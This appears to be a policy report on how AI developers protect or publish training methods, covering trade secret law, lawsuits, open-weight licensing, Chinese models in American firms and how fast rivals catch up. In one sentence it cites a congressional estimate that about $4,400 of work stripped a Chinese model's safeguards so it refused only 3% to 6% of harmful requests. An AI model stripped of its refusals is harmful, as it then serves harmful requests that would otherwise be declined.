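Both American crimes come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To prove economic espionage, the government must show beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign state, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*. It does not have to prove that the benefit was economic or that the owner was harmed. A private company counts as part of a foreign state only if that state substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. An engineer who steals a recipe to help an ordinary Chinese start-up may therefore be guilty only of the lesser crime. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google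 engineer, with both crimes.

The civil laws differ most in how much a court can award. Suppose a rival uses the stolen algorithm to cut the cost of one training run threefold, from $300 million to $100 million. An American court could treat the $200 million saved as unjust enrichment and award as much as $400 million more if the rival acted wilfully and maliciously. A Chinese court could award up to $1 billion for a serious and intentional violation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) aims to compensate the victim and does not require member states to allow punitive damages.

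If the owner can't prove the size of its loss or the rival's profit, the Chinese court chooses the amount and the maximum falls to 5 million yuan, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s National People’s Congress Passes Amended Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). That would be less than 0.5% of the $200 million saving.

New rules from China's market regulator, which took effect on 1 June 2026, make Chinese law clearer about AI by listing algorithms, computer programs and code among the information that can be secret. They also cover failed experiments (translated in China IP Law Update, *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations*, 2026). If an owner proves that a rival had access to a secret and uses substantially the same information, the regulator may find a violation unless the evidence shows a lawful source. The regulator can fine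 the rival and order it to stop, but cannot award damages. According to China IPR, both Chinese and foreign companies have rarely used this route, and scarce data make it hard to tell whether China's legal reforms have improved enforcement.

### Lawful ways to learn a secret

American, European and Chinese law all allow independent discovery. If a Chinese laboratory finds the threefold saving through its own experiments, it owes the American developer nothing.

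All three also allow reverse engineering of a lawfully obtained product. Anyone may examine the design of a model whose weights the developer has released. Outsiders have much less to study if the developer sells only the model's answers, and the terms of use usually forbid customers to reverse engineer the service. The EU directive allows such terms but lets national law limit them. Lawyers still dispute whether training another model on a model's answers counts as misappropriation.

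Publication is the most damaging way to lose a secret. The owner can sue the person who leaked it, but an engineer is unlikely to have $200 million to pay in damages, and anyone who learns the method after it becomes common knowledge is free to use it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court refused to stop a man from republishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court assumed that someone had originally obtained the secret improperly, but so many people had copied the program by then that little secrecy remained.

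### Engineers who change jobs

An engineer who leaves a laboratory may not take its files or reveal its secrets, but may still use the general skills learned there. The EU directive protects an employee's use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" at work, and the Chinese rules contain a similar exception. The line between skill and secret is hard to draw in AI research because the engineer remembers both. Knowing how to diagnose an unstable training run is a skill, while the exact settings that stabilised a particular model may be a secret.

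An employer could avoid this problem with a non-compete clause, which bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a fixed period. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, voids almost all such clauses, and since 2024 has also forbidden employers to enforce those signed in other states. Its courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, under which judges in some other states can restrict a former employee whose new job would almost certainly involve the old employer's secrets. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would create a non-compete clause the employee had never agreed to.

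Federal law sets a similar limit. Under the DTSA, a judge cannot stop someone from taking a job, and can restrict their work only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what they know.

China and Britain give employers more control than California does. Chinese law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with confidentiality duties, as long as the employer pays them during that time. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some researchers in Britain to clauses of up to a year. A year's delay would last for most or all of the lead that a threefold saving provides. California's rule therefore makes it easier for an engineer to leave an American laboratory for a Chinese one than to leave a Chinese laboratory for an American one. But it also lets American laboratories hire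 from each other quickly, which has helped methods spread within the country.

### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to connect an engineer's knowledge to a new employer. Eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at around the same time in 2025. In August, xAI sued one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and alleged that he had copied its source code to a personal account. It sued OpenAI the following month. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or even knew about the supposed secrets.

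Judge Rita Lin agreed in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She found allegations about OpenAI's own conduct "notably absent" (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*). xAI's new complaint focused on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to xAI, his slides covered its training recipes, what had caused problems in training and which methods had worked best.

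Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend the complaint. She wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself encourage them to reveal secrets. She also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's interviewers should have recognised any secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI did not allege that the label named xAI as the owner, and it was unclear whether Li had displayed the slides at all. The interviewers could also have thought the label referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment process private.

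Lin held that even if the interviewers had known, hearing a secret is not enough. Under the DTSA, a company "acquires" a secret only through active conduct, and xAI had described passive receipt.

The ruling decided only whether xAI had alleged enough against OpenAI to continue, not whether Li took or revealed anything. But most of the evidence of what OpenAI's engineers learned and did would be in OpenAI's records, which xAI could demand in this case only if its complaint survived. xAI had asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation, and Lin answered that it should have finished investigating before it sued.

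xAI's earlier success against Li also weakened its later case. A judge temporarily barred him from working at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer. That protected xAI's files, but since Li never started the job, as Beck Reed Riden points out, there was no basis to infer that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Trade secret owners in other industries have won with indirect evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused a former executive of taking its code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after the executive's last day, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed the system independently in that time. The judge granted an injunction before trial. AI developers will find this argument harder to use, because rivals release better models every few months without stealing anything.

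Beck Reed Riden adds that even the builders of language models cannot fully explain how the models work, so it may be impossible to trace a stolen file's effect on a finished model. This is an obstacle for an outsider who can see only the model. It matters less if a court can order the defendant to hand over its training code, logs and internal messages, though a foreign laboratory is the defendant least likely to comply. Those records can show directly that the defendant used a stolen recipe.

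### Theft and use abroad

The DTSA applies to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Motorola Solutions, an American maker of two-way radios, used the second rule against Hytera, a Chinese competitor. Hytera had hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that Hytera had brought its foreign conduct under the DTSA by marketing the resulting radios at American trade shows, so Motorola could recover profits from Hytera's sales around the world. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and twice that amount in exemplary damages.

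The same reasoning could cover a foreign AI company that trains a model abroad with a stolen recipe and markets it to Americans. If the thief copied the recipe from a server in California, the theft would be an act in the United States. Trade secret law therefore reaches further than a US patent.

An owner can also ask the US International Trade Commission to ban imports. Amsted, an American company, had licensed foundries in China to use its secret process for casting railway wheels. TianRui, a Chinese competitor, hired nine employees from one of those foundries and began making similar wheels. The commission barred the wheels for ten years, and the Federal Circuit upheld the ban in *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), although all the misappropriation had taken place in China. The court reasoned that the commission was regulating imports into the United States, not conduct in China. China IPR expects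 the commission to go on applying American standards in such cases.

An import ban works even if the foreign company has no American property, because customs officers enforce it at the border. It could stop a robot or phone that contains a model trained with a stolen recipe. But, as with patents, it would not stop a model that customers download or use online.

Since October 2025, China's own law has also applied to unfair competition abroad that harms Chinese businesses or consumers, according to INTA, an international association of trademark owners. A Chinese AI developer could therefore use it to sue an American competitor in China.

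### Collecting the money

An owner who wins a trade secret lawsuit gets only as much money as it can collect from the defendant. Hytera had American customers and subsidiaries, yet it paid court-ordered royalties only after a judge held it in contempt in 2023. A laboratory with no bank accounts, offices or revenue in the United States can ignore the lawsuit. The court can then rule against it by default, but has nothing there to seize.

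The owner would next have to ask a court in the laboratory's own country to enforce the judgment. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, and its courts have enforced only a few American ones. At the end of 2021, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made recognition of foreign judgments easier in general but excluded intellectual property and unfair competition cases, which under Chinese law include trade secret cases.

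The alternative is to sue in China from the start. A Chinese court can order a Chinese company to stop and can seize its property. But the American developer would have to explain its secret to that court and gather evidence without the broad exchange of documents that American courts order. Since 2019, Chinese law has shifted part of the burden of proof to the defendant in civil trade secret cases, which should help, but China IPR describes the rule's use as spotty. The US government can also sanction foreign trade secret thieves, though sanctions do not compensate the owner.

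An American judgment can still put pressure on companies that do business with the foreign laboratory. An American cloud provider that hosted weights after learning they were stolen could be liable too, so the laboratory might lose its American distribution even if it never paid the judgment.

### Disclosure required by law

Governments can require developers to reveal some of what they keep secret. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document how they trained those models, including the methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the amount of compute used. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The EU directive on trade secrets does not let a company refuse a disclosure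 that the law requires.

Officials who receive this information must keep it confidential, so it legally remains a trade secret, but another organisation then holds a description of the method, which gives a foreign intelligence service another target. The act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Anything in that summary stops being secret, but a developer can describe its sources in general terms without revealing how it selected and cleaned the text.

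California has two disclosure laws for AI developers. One requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued the state over it in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. The other requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans but lets them remove trade secrets first.

Employees may also disclose secrets in some circumstances. Under the DTSA, an engineer who reports a suspected crime to a government official in confidence is not liable for revealing a trade secret in the report. The EU directive goes further and covers people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest, which can include telling a journalist.

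## What does open publication protect, and what does it give away?

A developer that publishes a method lets every rival, at home or abroad, learn and use it for free. In return, the developer gets credit for the discovery and remains free to use the method, because nobody can validly patent something that is already public. It no longer has to guard the method, but thieves can still take whatever the publication leaves out, such as the best settings or the model weights.

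Protection against later patents matters most to a developer that would otherwise keep its method secret and risk a rival patenting it. Publishing the method largely removes that risk in every country at once, and costs far less than applying for a patent in each.

### Defensive publication

Publishing an invention to stop others from patenting it is called defensive publication. IBM did this from 1958 to 1998 in its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, which described inventions the company wanted to keep using but had not chosen to patent.

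Suppose the threefold saving comes from a small model that reads the training text first and picks the passages from which the large model will learn most. The developer could protect its freedom to use this method in four steps:

1. Describe the method in full. A document defeats a later patent claim for lack of novelty only if it contains every element of the claim, in enough detail for a skilled engineer to carry it out. A blog post that announces "a threefold saving from better data selection" would block almost nothing. The developer has to explain how the small model scores a passage and how the scores decide what the large model reads. It does not have to release code, weights or the record of failed experiments.
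2. Describe the variants. A general description does not always prevent a patent on a specific version, so the developer should add other ways to score passages and the range of model sizes that work.
3. Publish where engineers will find it. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), the Federal Circuit refused to count a paper on a student's personal web page as prior art, because nothing showed that a skilled person could have located it. A preprint server or a journal avoids this problem. Some disclosure journals accept anonymous entries, which hide the inventor from rivals but give up the credit.
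4. Publish before a rival applies. Patent applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so the developer may not know for that long whether it was in time.

A rival can still patent an improvement that would not have been obvious from the publication. For example, the rival might find a formula for the size of the small model that halves the cost again, or a way to score passages on a particular Chinese chip. If it patents the improvement in China, the developer may still use the original method there, but not the improved version. A rival is less likely to get a patent for applying the published method to a new subject, as in the ship-counting example in China's guidelines.

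Publication gives no protection from patents that others already hold or have applied for. Examiners also sometimes miss a relevant paper and grant a later applicant a patent anyway. The developer can then use the paper to challenge the patent, but at its own expense and, for a Chinese patent, in China.

A developer can also apply for a patent and publish soon afterwards, as Google did with the Transformer.

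### Methods, code and weights

| What the developer publishes | What a foreign laboratory gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The idea and evidence that it works | Chips, training data, working code and any settings left out of the paper |
| Code | A working version, including details that papers often omit | Chips and training data |
| Weights | A finished model that it can run, adapt and build into products | Chips to run the model, and its own method and data to train the next one |

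A published method is most useful to readers who already train large models, because it makes every later run cheaper, while published weights are most useful to readers who could not have trained such a model. Publishing weights also discloses part of the method, because an engineer needs to know the network's design to run them.

A developer can stop releasing new versions, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

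### What an open licence can forbid

Copyright covers the wording of a paper or program, not the ideas in it. No licence can therefore stop a reader, at home or abroad, from writing new code that implements a published method, and only a patent could.

A licence has more force over the code itself and can require users to credit the author and mark their changes. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, the Federal Circuit held that ignoring such conditions can infringe copyright. The GNU General Public License also requires anyone who distributes a modified program to share its source code. But a laboratory that runs the program only in its own data centre doesn't distribute it, so it can keep its improvements secret.

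Whether copyright covers model weights is unsettled, because they come from a training run rather than a human author. If it does not, a licence for the weights is only a contract, which binds those who accept it but perhaps not someone who gets a copy from a third party.

A developer can also write a licence that excludes particular users, such as foreign armies. Such a licence does not meet the best-known definition of "open source", maintained by the Open Source Initiative, because that definition forbids discrimination against any group or field of use. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that experts disagree about what open-source AI means and that critics accuse some developers of "openwashing", or claiming the label without following the principles.

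### Llama and China's military

Meta's Llama models became the main test of such restrictions. Meta released the weights but required any service with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence, and it banned military use, espionage and weapons development.

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a model for military questions and dialogue built on an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aircraft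 maker with links to the PLA described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang noted that the company had few ways to enforce that policy because the models were public. To sue, Meta would have had to bring a licence claim against Chinese military institutions, probably in China. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes* reported that Meta soon afterwards changed its rules to let American defence agencies and contractors use Llama.

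The PLA may have gained little from adapting Llama. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some other models but did not say how they measured performance, and Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. The researchers had adapted Llama with only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The paper does not show that any unit used ChatBIT.

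By 2026 the PLA could choose from stronger Chinese models. In July a tender for a PLA cyber training facility required the supplier to include DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If Meta had never released Llama, Chinese military researchers would have started later but would still have a model today.

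### Chinese methods in Western models

Western developers have also taken up methods that Chinese laboratories published. One of the most widely used is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek described in February 2024 and used the following year to train its R1 reasoning model. The usual method at the time trained a second large model to predict how well the first would do on each problem, so that the developer could tell whether an answer was better than expected. GRPO does without the second model. The model under training answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer's score with the group's:

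advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answer more likely and the reasoning in the wrong answers less likely. Leaving out the second model saves memory and compute.

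The French developer Mistral used a modified GRPO for its first reasoning model in June 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, used another version for its Olmo 3 models. Mistral also based the network of its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on the design DeepSeek had published a year earlier. Both developers disclosed what they had borrowed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use the same methods, but they reveal too little about their training for outsiders to tell.

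### American companies and Chinese weights

Chinese weights have spread further than Chinese methods, because a company can use them without training a model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on the practice, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China. They had obtained documents and briefings from three companies:

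| Company | What it told the investigators |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. An assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | Has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor coding tool | Built its Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI |

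The companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The chairs found no American open-weight model that combined all three qualities. In the ranking they consulted, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading public collection.

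The chairs objected mainly to dependence on Chinese models, which they compared to the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Evidence from DoorDash only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but told the investigators it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A company can also keep running weights it has downloaded, whatever the developer later decides. The risk is greater for future versions, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

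Another objection was that buyers often cannot tell which model they are using. The origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified it. The chairs also warned that users can remove a model's safeguards once they have the weights. Bot Mutiny reports their estimate that it took about $4,400 to make a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu refuse only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from roughly 95%. That problem affects any open-weight model, including American ones. Finally, the chairs accused Chinese developers of building some of their models' abilities by harvesting answers from American systems.

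The state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that Chinese experts rejected the inquiry as politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The developers gained influence but no revenue from these two large foreign users, and the chairs wrote that state investment and subsidised computing cover the developers' heavy losses. A private American developer that gives away its weights needs another way to pay for training.

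### Does openness help the developer or its rivals?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined why a company might publish methods that others can copy. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a period of exclusive use even after publishing. Original research also keeps a company's staff able to understand and use others' discoveries. And a company can profit if it owns something that the published method makes more valuable. Nvidia, for example, gives away its Nemotron models but sells the chips that run them.

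Bostrom also argued that openness helps with recruitment. Researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation with other scientists and future employers, and the best young researchers have the most to gain. A company can let them publish and still patent its methods, since publishing rules out only secrecy.

Recent evidence on recruitment is mixed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The founder of Zeki Data, which compiled the figures, pointed out that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules. But staff also blamed rival pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to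 Anthropic, which keeps its training methods secret and hired 22 people for each one it lost in 2025. A laboratory can evidently recruit despite secrecy when it offers enough money and interesting work.

Another argument for openness is that a widely used free release becomes the standard that others build on. This is an explicit aim of Chinese policy. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports that tie users to Chinese technology. When American engineers learn to adapt Qwen and write tools for it, they make it more useful to the next company. Wide adoption gives the developer influence, but it does not stop a rival from using the release or entitle the developer to payment.

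Critics object that publication helps rivals, and Bostrom explains how. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the frontier and the leader has less time to spare. Bostrom was mainly worried about safety. A leader that needed six months to test a way of controlling a very advanced system could do so without losing its lead only if every less careful rival was at least six months behind.

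The same reasoning applies between countries. When everyone shares algorithms, a country with more chips keeps that advantage, but a country short of chips can do more with the ones it has. An American laboratory that publishes a compute-saving method therefore helps Chinese laboratories most, since they cannot freely buy the best chips. This is the strongest reason for an American developer not to publish such a method while it is new.

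Withholding training methods protects a lead for only a limited time. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. By then the main American laboratories had stopped publishing how they trained their best models. Secrecy did not prevent the gap from narrowing, though it might have narrowed faster if they had kept publishing.

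Hall and colleagues draw on an argument from computer security. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, partly because outsiders who can study a design find its flaws. This is a good reason to publish safety methods and the design of security systems. But it has little bearing on the theft of algorithms, because a cryptographer can publish the cipher and keep the key secret, whereas an AI developer's valuable secret is the method itself.

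### The retreat from publishing

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. OpenAI published the size and design of GPT-3 in 2020. Three years later, its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Google DeepMind, which had published more than most, tightened its rules too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher told the newspaper, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers also said the company held back work that showed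 Google's models performing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

A six-month embargo is a compromise between secrecy and publication. If costs fall sixfold a year, a method that cuts them threefold gives a seven-month lead, and the embargo would cover most of it. The researchers still get credit when the paper appears, and the company can apply for a patent before then. But another team could publish or patent the method first.

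Several measurements suggest a wider retreat, though none of them tracks unpublished methods directly:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average score of developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, out of 100 | 58 in 2024, 40 in 2025 |
| Companies that agreed to submit a report to the index, as a share of those contacted | 74% in 2024, 30% in 2025 |
| Industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |

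*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about their training data and compute. Scores fell from the previous index, partly because of new questions and newly added companies, including xAI and Alibaba. Most of the companies scored in both years also did worse, although IBM and the business software company Writer improved, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

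The funding figures come from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) and end before the most secretive period. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five conferences up to 2024, also finds that the share of papers with an industry author has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. These counts leave out the blog posts and technical reports in which companies now announce much of their work.

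OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some American companies release weights for models below the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still publish safety research, but its scope has narrowed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading companies and universities, and found that the companies increasingly concentrated on topics that arise before a model's release.

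Chinese companies have stayed more open than American ones. They consistently published more papers, according to a preprint described in a *Science* article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. American engineers can therefore read in some detail how DeepSeek trained its models, and learn much more than Chinese engineers can from anything OpenAI, Anthropic or Google publishes about theirs.

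## Why is an algorithm hard to keep once its results are known?

A developer that stops publishing its methods still has to sell its models, and each release gives rivals evidence of how the developer made them. Rivals can see what a model does, how fast it runs and what it costs, and trade secret law lets them use that evidence to find a method of their own.

### What a result gives away

Rivals learn from a new model mainly that its results are possible. Suppose a laboratory can think of ten ways to cut its training costs to a third, but sees only a 20% chance that one of them works. Testing each one costs $20 million, and success would save $200 million on the next training run. Each test has a 2% chance of success, so its expected saving is only $4 million, and the laboratory has no reason to begin.

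If a competitor then demonstrates the saving, and the laboratory becomes certain that one of its ten ideas works, finding it will take 5.5 tests on average and cost $110 million, so the search pays for itself. If a remark by one of the competitor's engineers then rules out all but two of the ideas, the average cost falls to $30 million.

Knowing that a result is possible can help others reproduce it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and others broke soon afterwards. One example it gives is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had made little information public.

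A model's speed and price also give clues to its design. A model that answers quickly and cheaply probably does less arithmetic for each word, which suggests a smaller network or one that uses only part of itself at a time. Epoch AI infers from their speed that OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they are based on. These clues are ambiguous, because a developer may also have better chips or be selling at a loss.

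Some methods are also easier to spot than others. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that outsiders can easily spot the idea of a reasoning model, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace. They consulted 20 experts in security and AI, who rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Some said even a major idea could leak through a casual conversation at a party. Situational Awareness' 2024 essay *Lock down the labs* made the same complaint about parties in San Francisco.

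### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, whereas earlier models usually began their answer at once. It solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave rivals a good deal of useful information about its reasoning model, though it did not explain how to train one. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for the model's reasoning ability, and published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with training compute and with the time the model took on each answer. It described how the model corrected its mistakes, broke hard steps into easier ones and changed approach when stuck. It also published the model's reasoning on several sample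 problems.

Users of OpenAI's o1 saw only a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the rest. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers still had to pay for the hidden text. Three members of the o1 team discussed the model's use of reasoning and backtracking on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*.

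OpenAI did not publish how it scored the model's reasoning during training. A rival could grade every step or only the final answer, and start with or without human examples. DeepSeek had to run its own experiments to choose among these options.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | OpenAI is already working on the project behind o1, known as Q* |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, its cheaper form of reinforcement learning |
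| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases a preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of its own reasoning model |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper on its training |
| 17 September 2025 | *Nature* publishes a peer-reviewed version of the paper |

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one of which, R1-Zero, began as a language model that DeepSeek had already pretrained. The team gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model tried each problem 16 times. The program rewarded correct final answers and a required layout but didn't judge the reasoning in between, and the team supplied no human examples of good reasoning. During training, the model began to write longer answers, check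 its work and try alternatives. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the team built R1 in stages:

1. They trained the pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, which they had made by rewriting R1-Zero's output.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
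3. They collected about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them correct reasoning from the improved model, and trained on those.
4. They finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's o1 closely just over four months after OpenAI announced it. Its R1 model scored 79.8% on the AIME, and o1 scored 79.2% by the same measure. DeepSeek already had a suitable training algorithm, GRPO, so that is how long a well-prepared rival took.

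The *Nature* version added the cost of training R1. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on it, on top of roughly $6 million for the pretrained model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These figures exclude chip purchases and earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

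Some researchers at OpenAI reportedly believed that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' answers, and how much outside help it had is still disputed. DeepSeek told the journal's reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI models. They therefore repeated the experiment on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on the AIME, while Alibaba's finished version scored 7.9%. The experiment is good evidence that the method works without o1's reasoning, but it can't establish what R1 was trained on. One of the reviewers told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, although other laboratories' replications suggested that DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's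 examples.

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee in April that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative". She warned against basing policy on the assumption that their advances come only from theft.

### How long a lead lasts

Industrial secrets leaked quickly long before AI. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturers and found that rivals generally knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how it worked in detail within about a year of its development. Rivals still needed time and money to catch up. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation cost on average about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

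Estimates for AI instead measure how long a follower takes to match a leader's test scores. *How far behind are open models?* describes one method, which is to divide each test into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and count the months between the first closed model to reach each level and the first model with downloadable weights to do so.

| Leading model | First open-weight model to match it | Delay |
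|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 16 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 7 months |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (2026) | 3.4 months |

The comparisons with the two older OpenAI models come from SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, and the GPT-5.4 comparison comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). The two sources use different sets of tests, so the table gives only a rough trend.

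In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate was three months. The delay varies by skill, and was about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI also estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons cover many of the same models, but the seven-month average includes earlier years, when Chinese models took longer to catch up.

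Even when the delay is short, the difference in ability can be large. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 at 51 points on the index that yaroslavvb used, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

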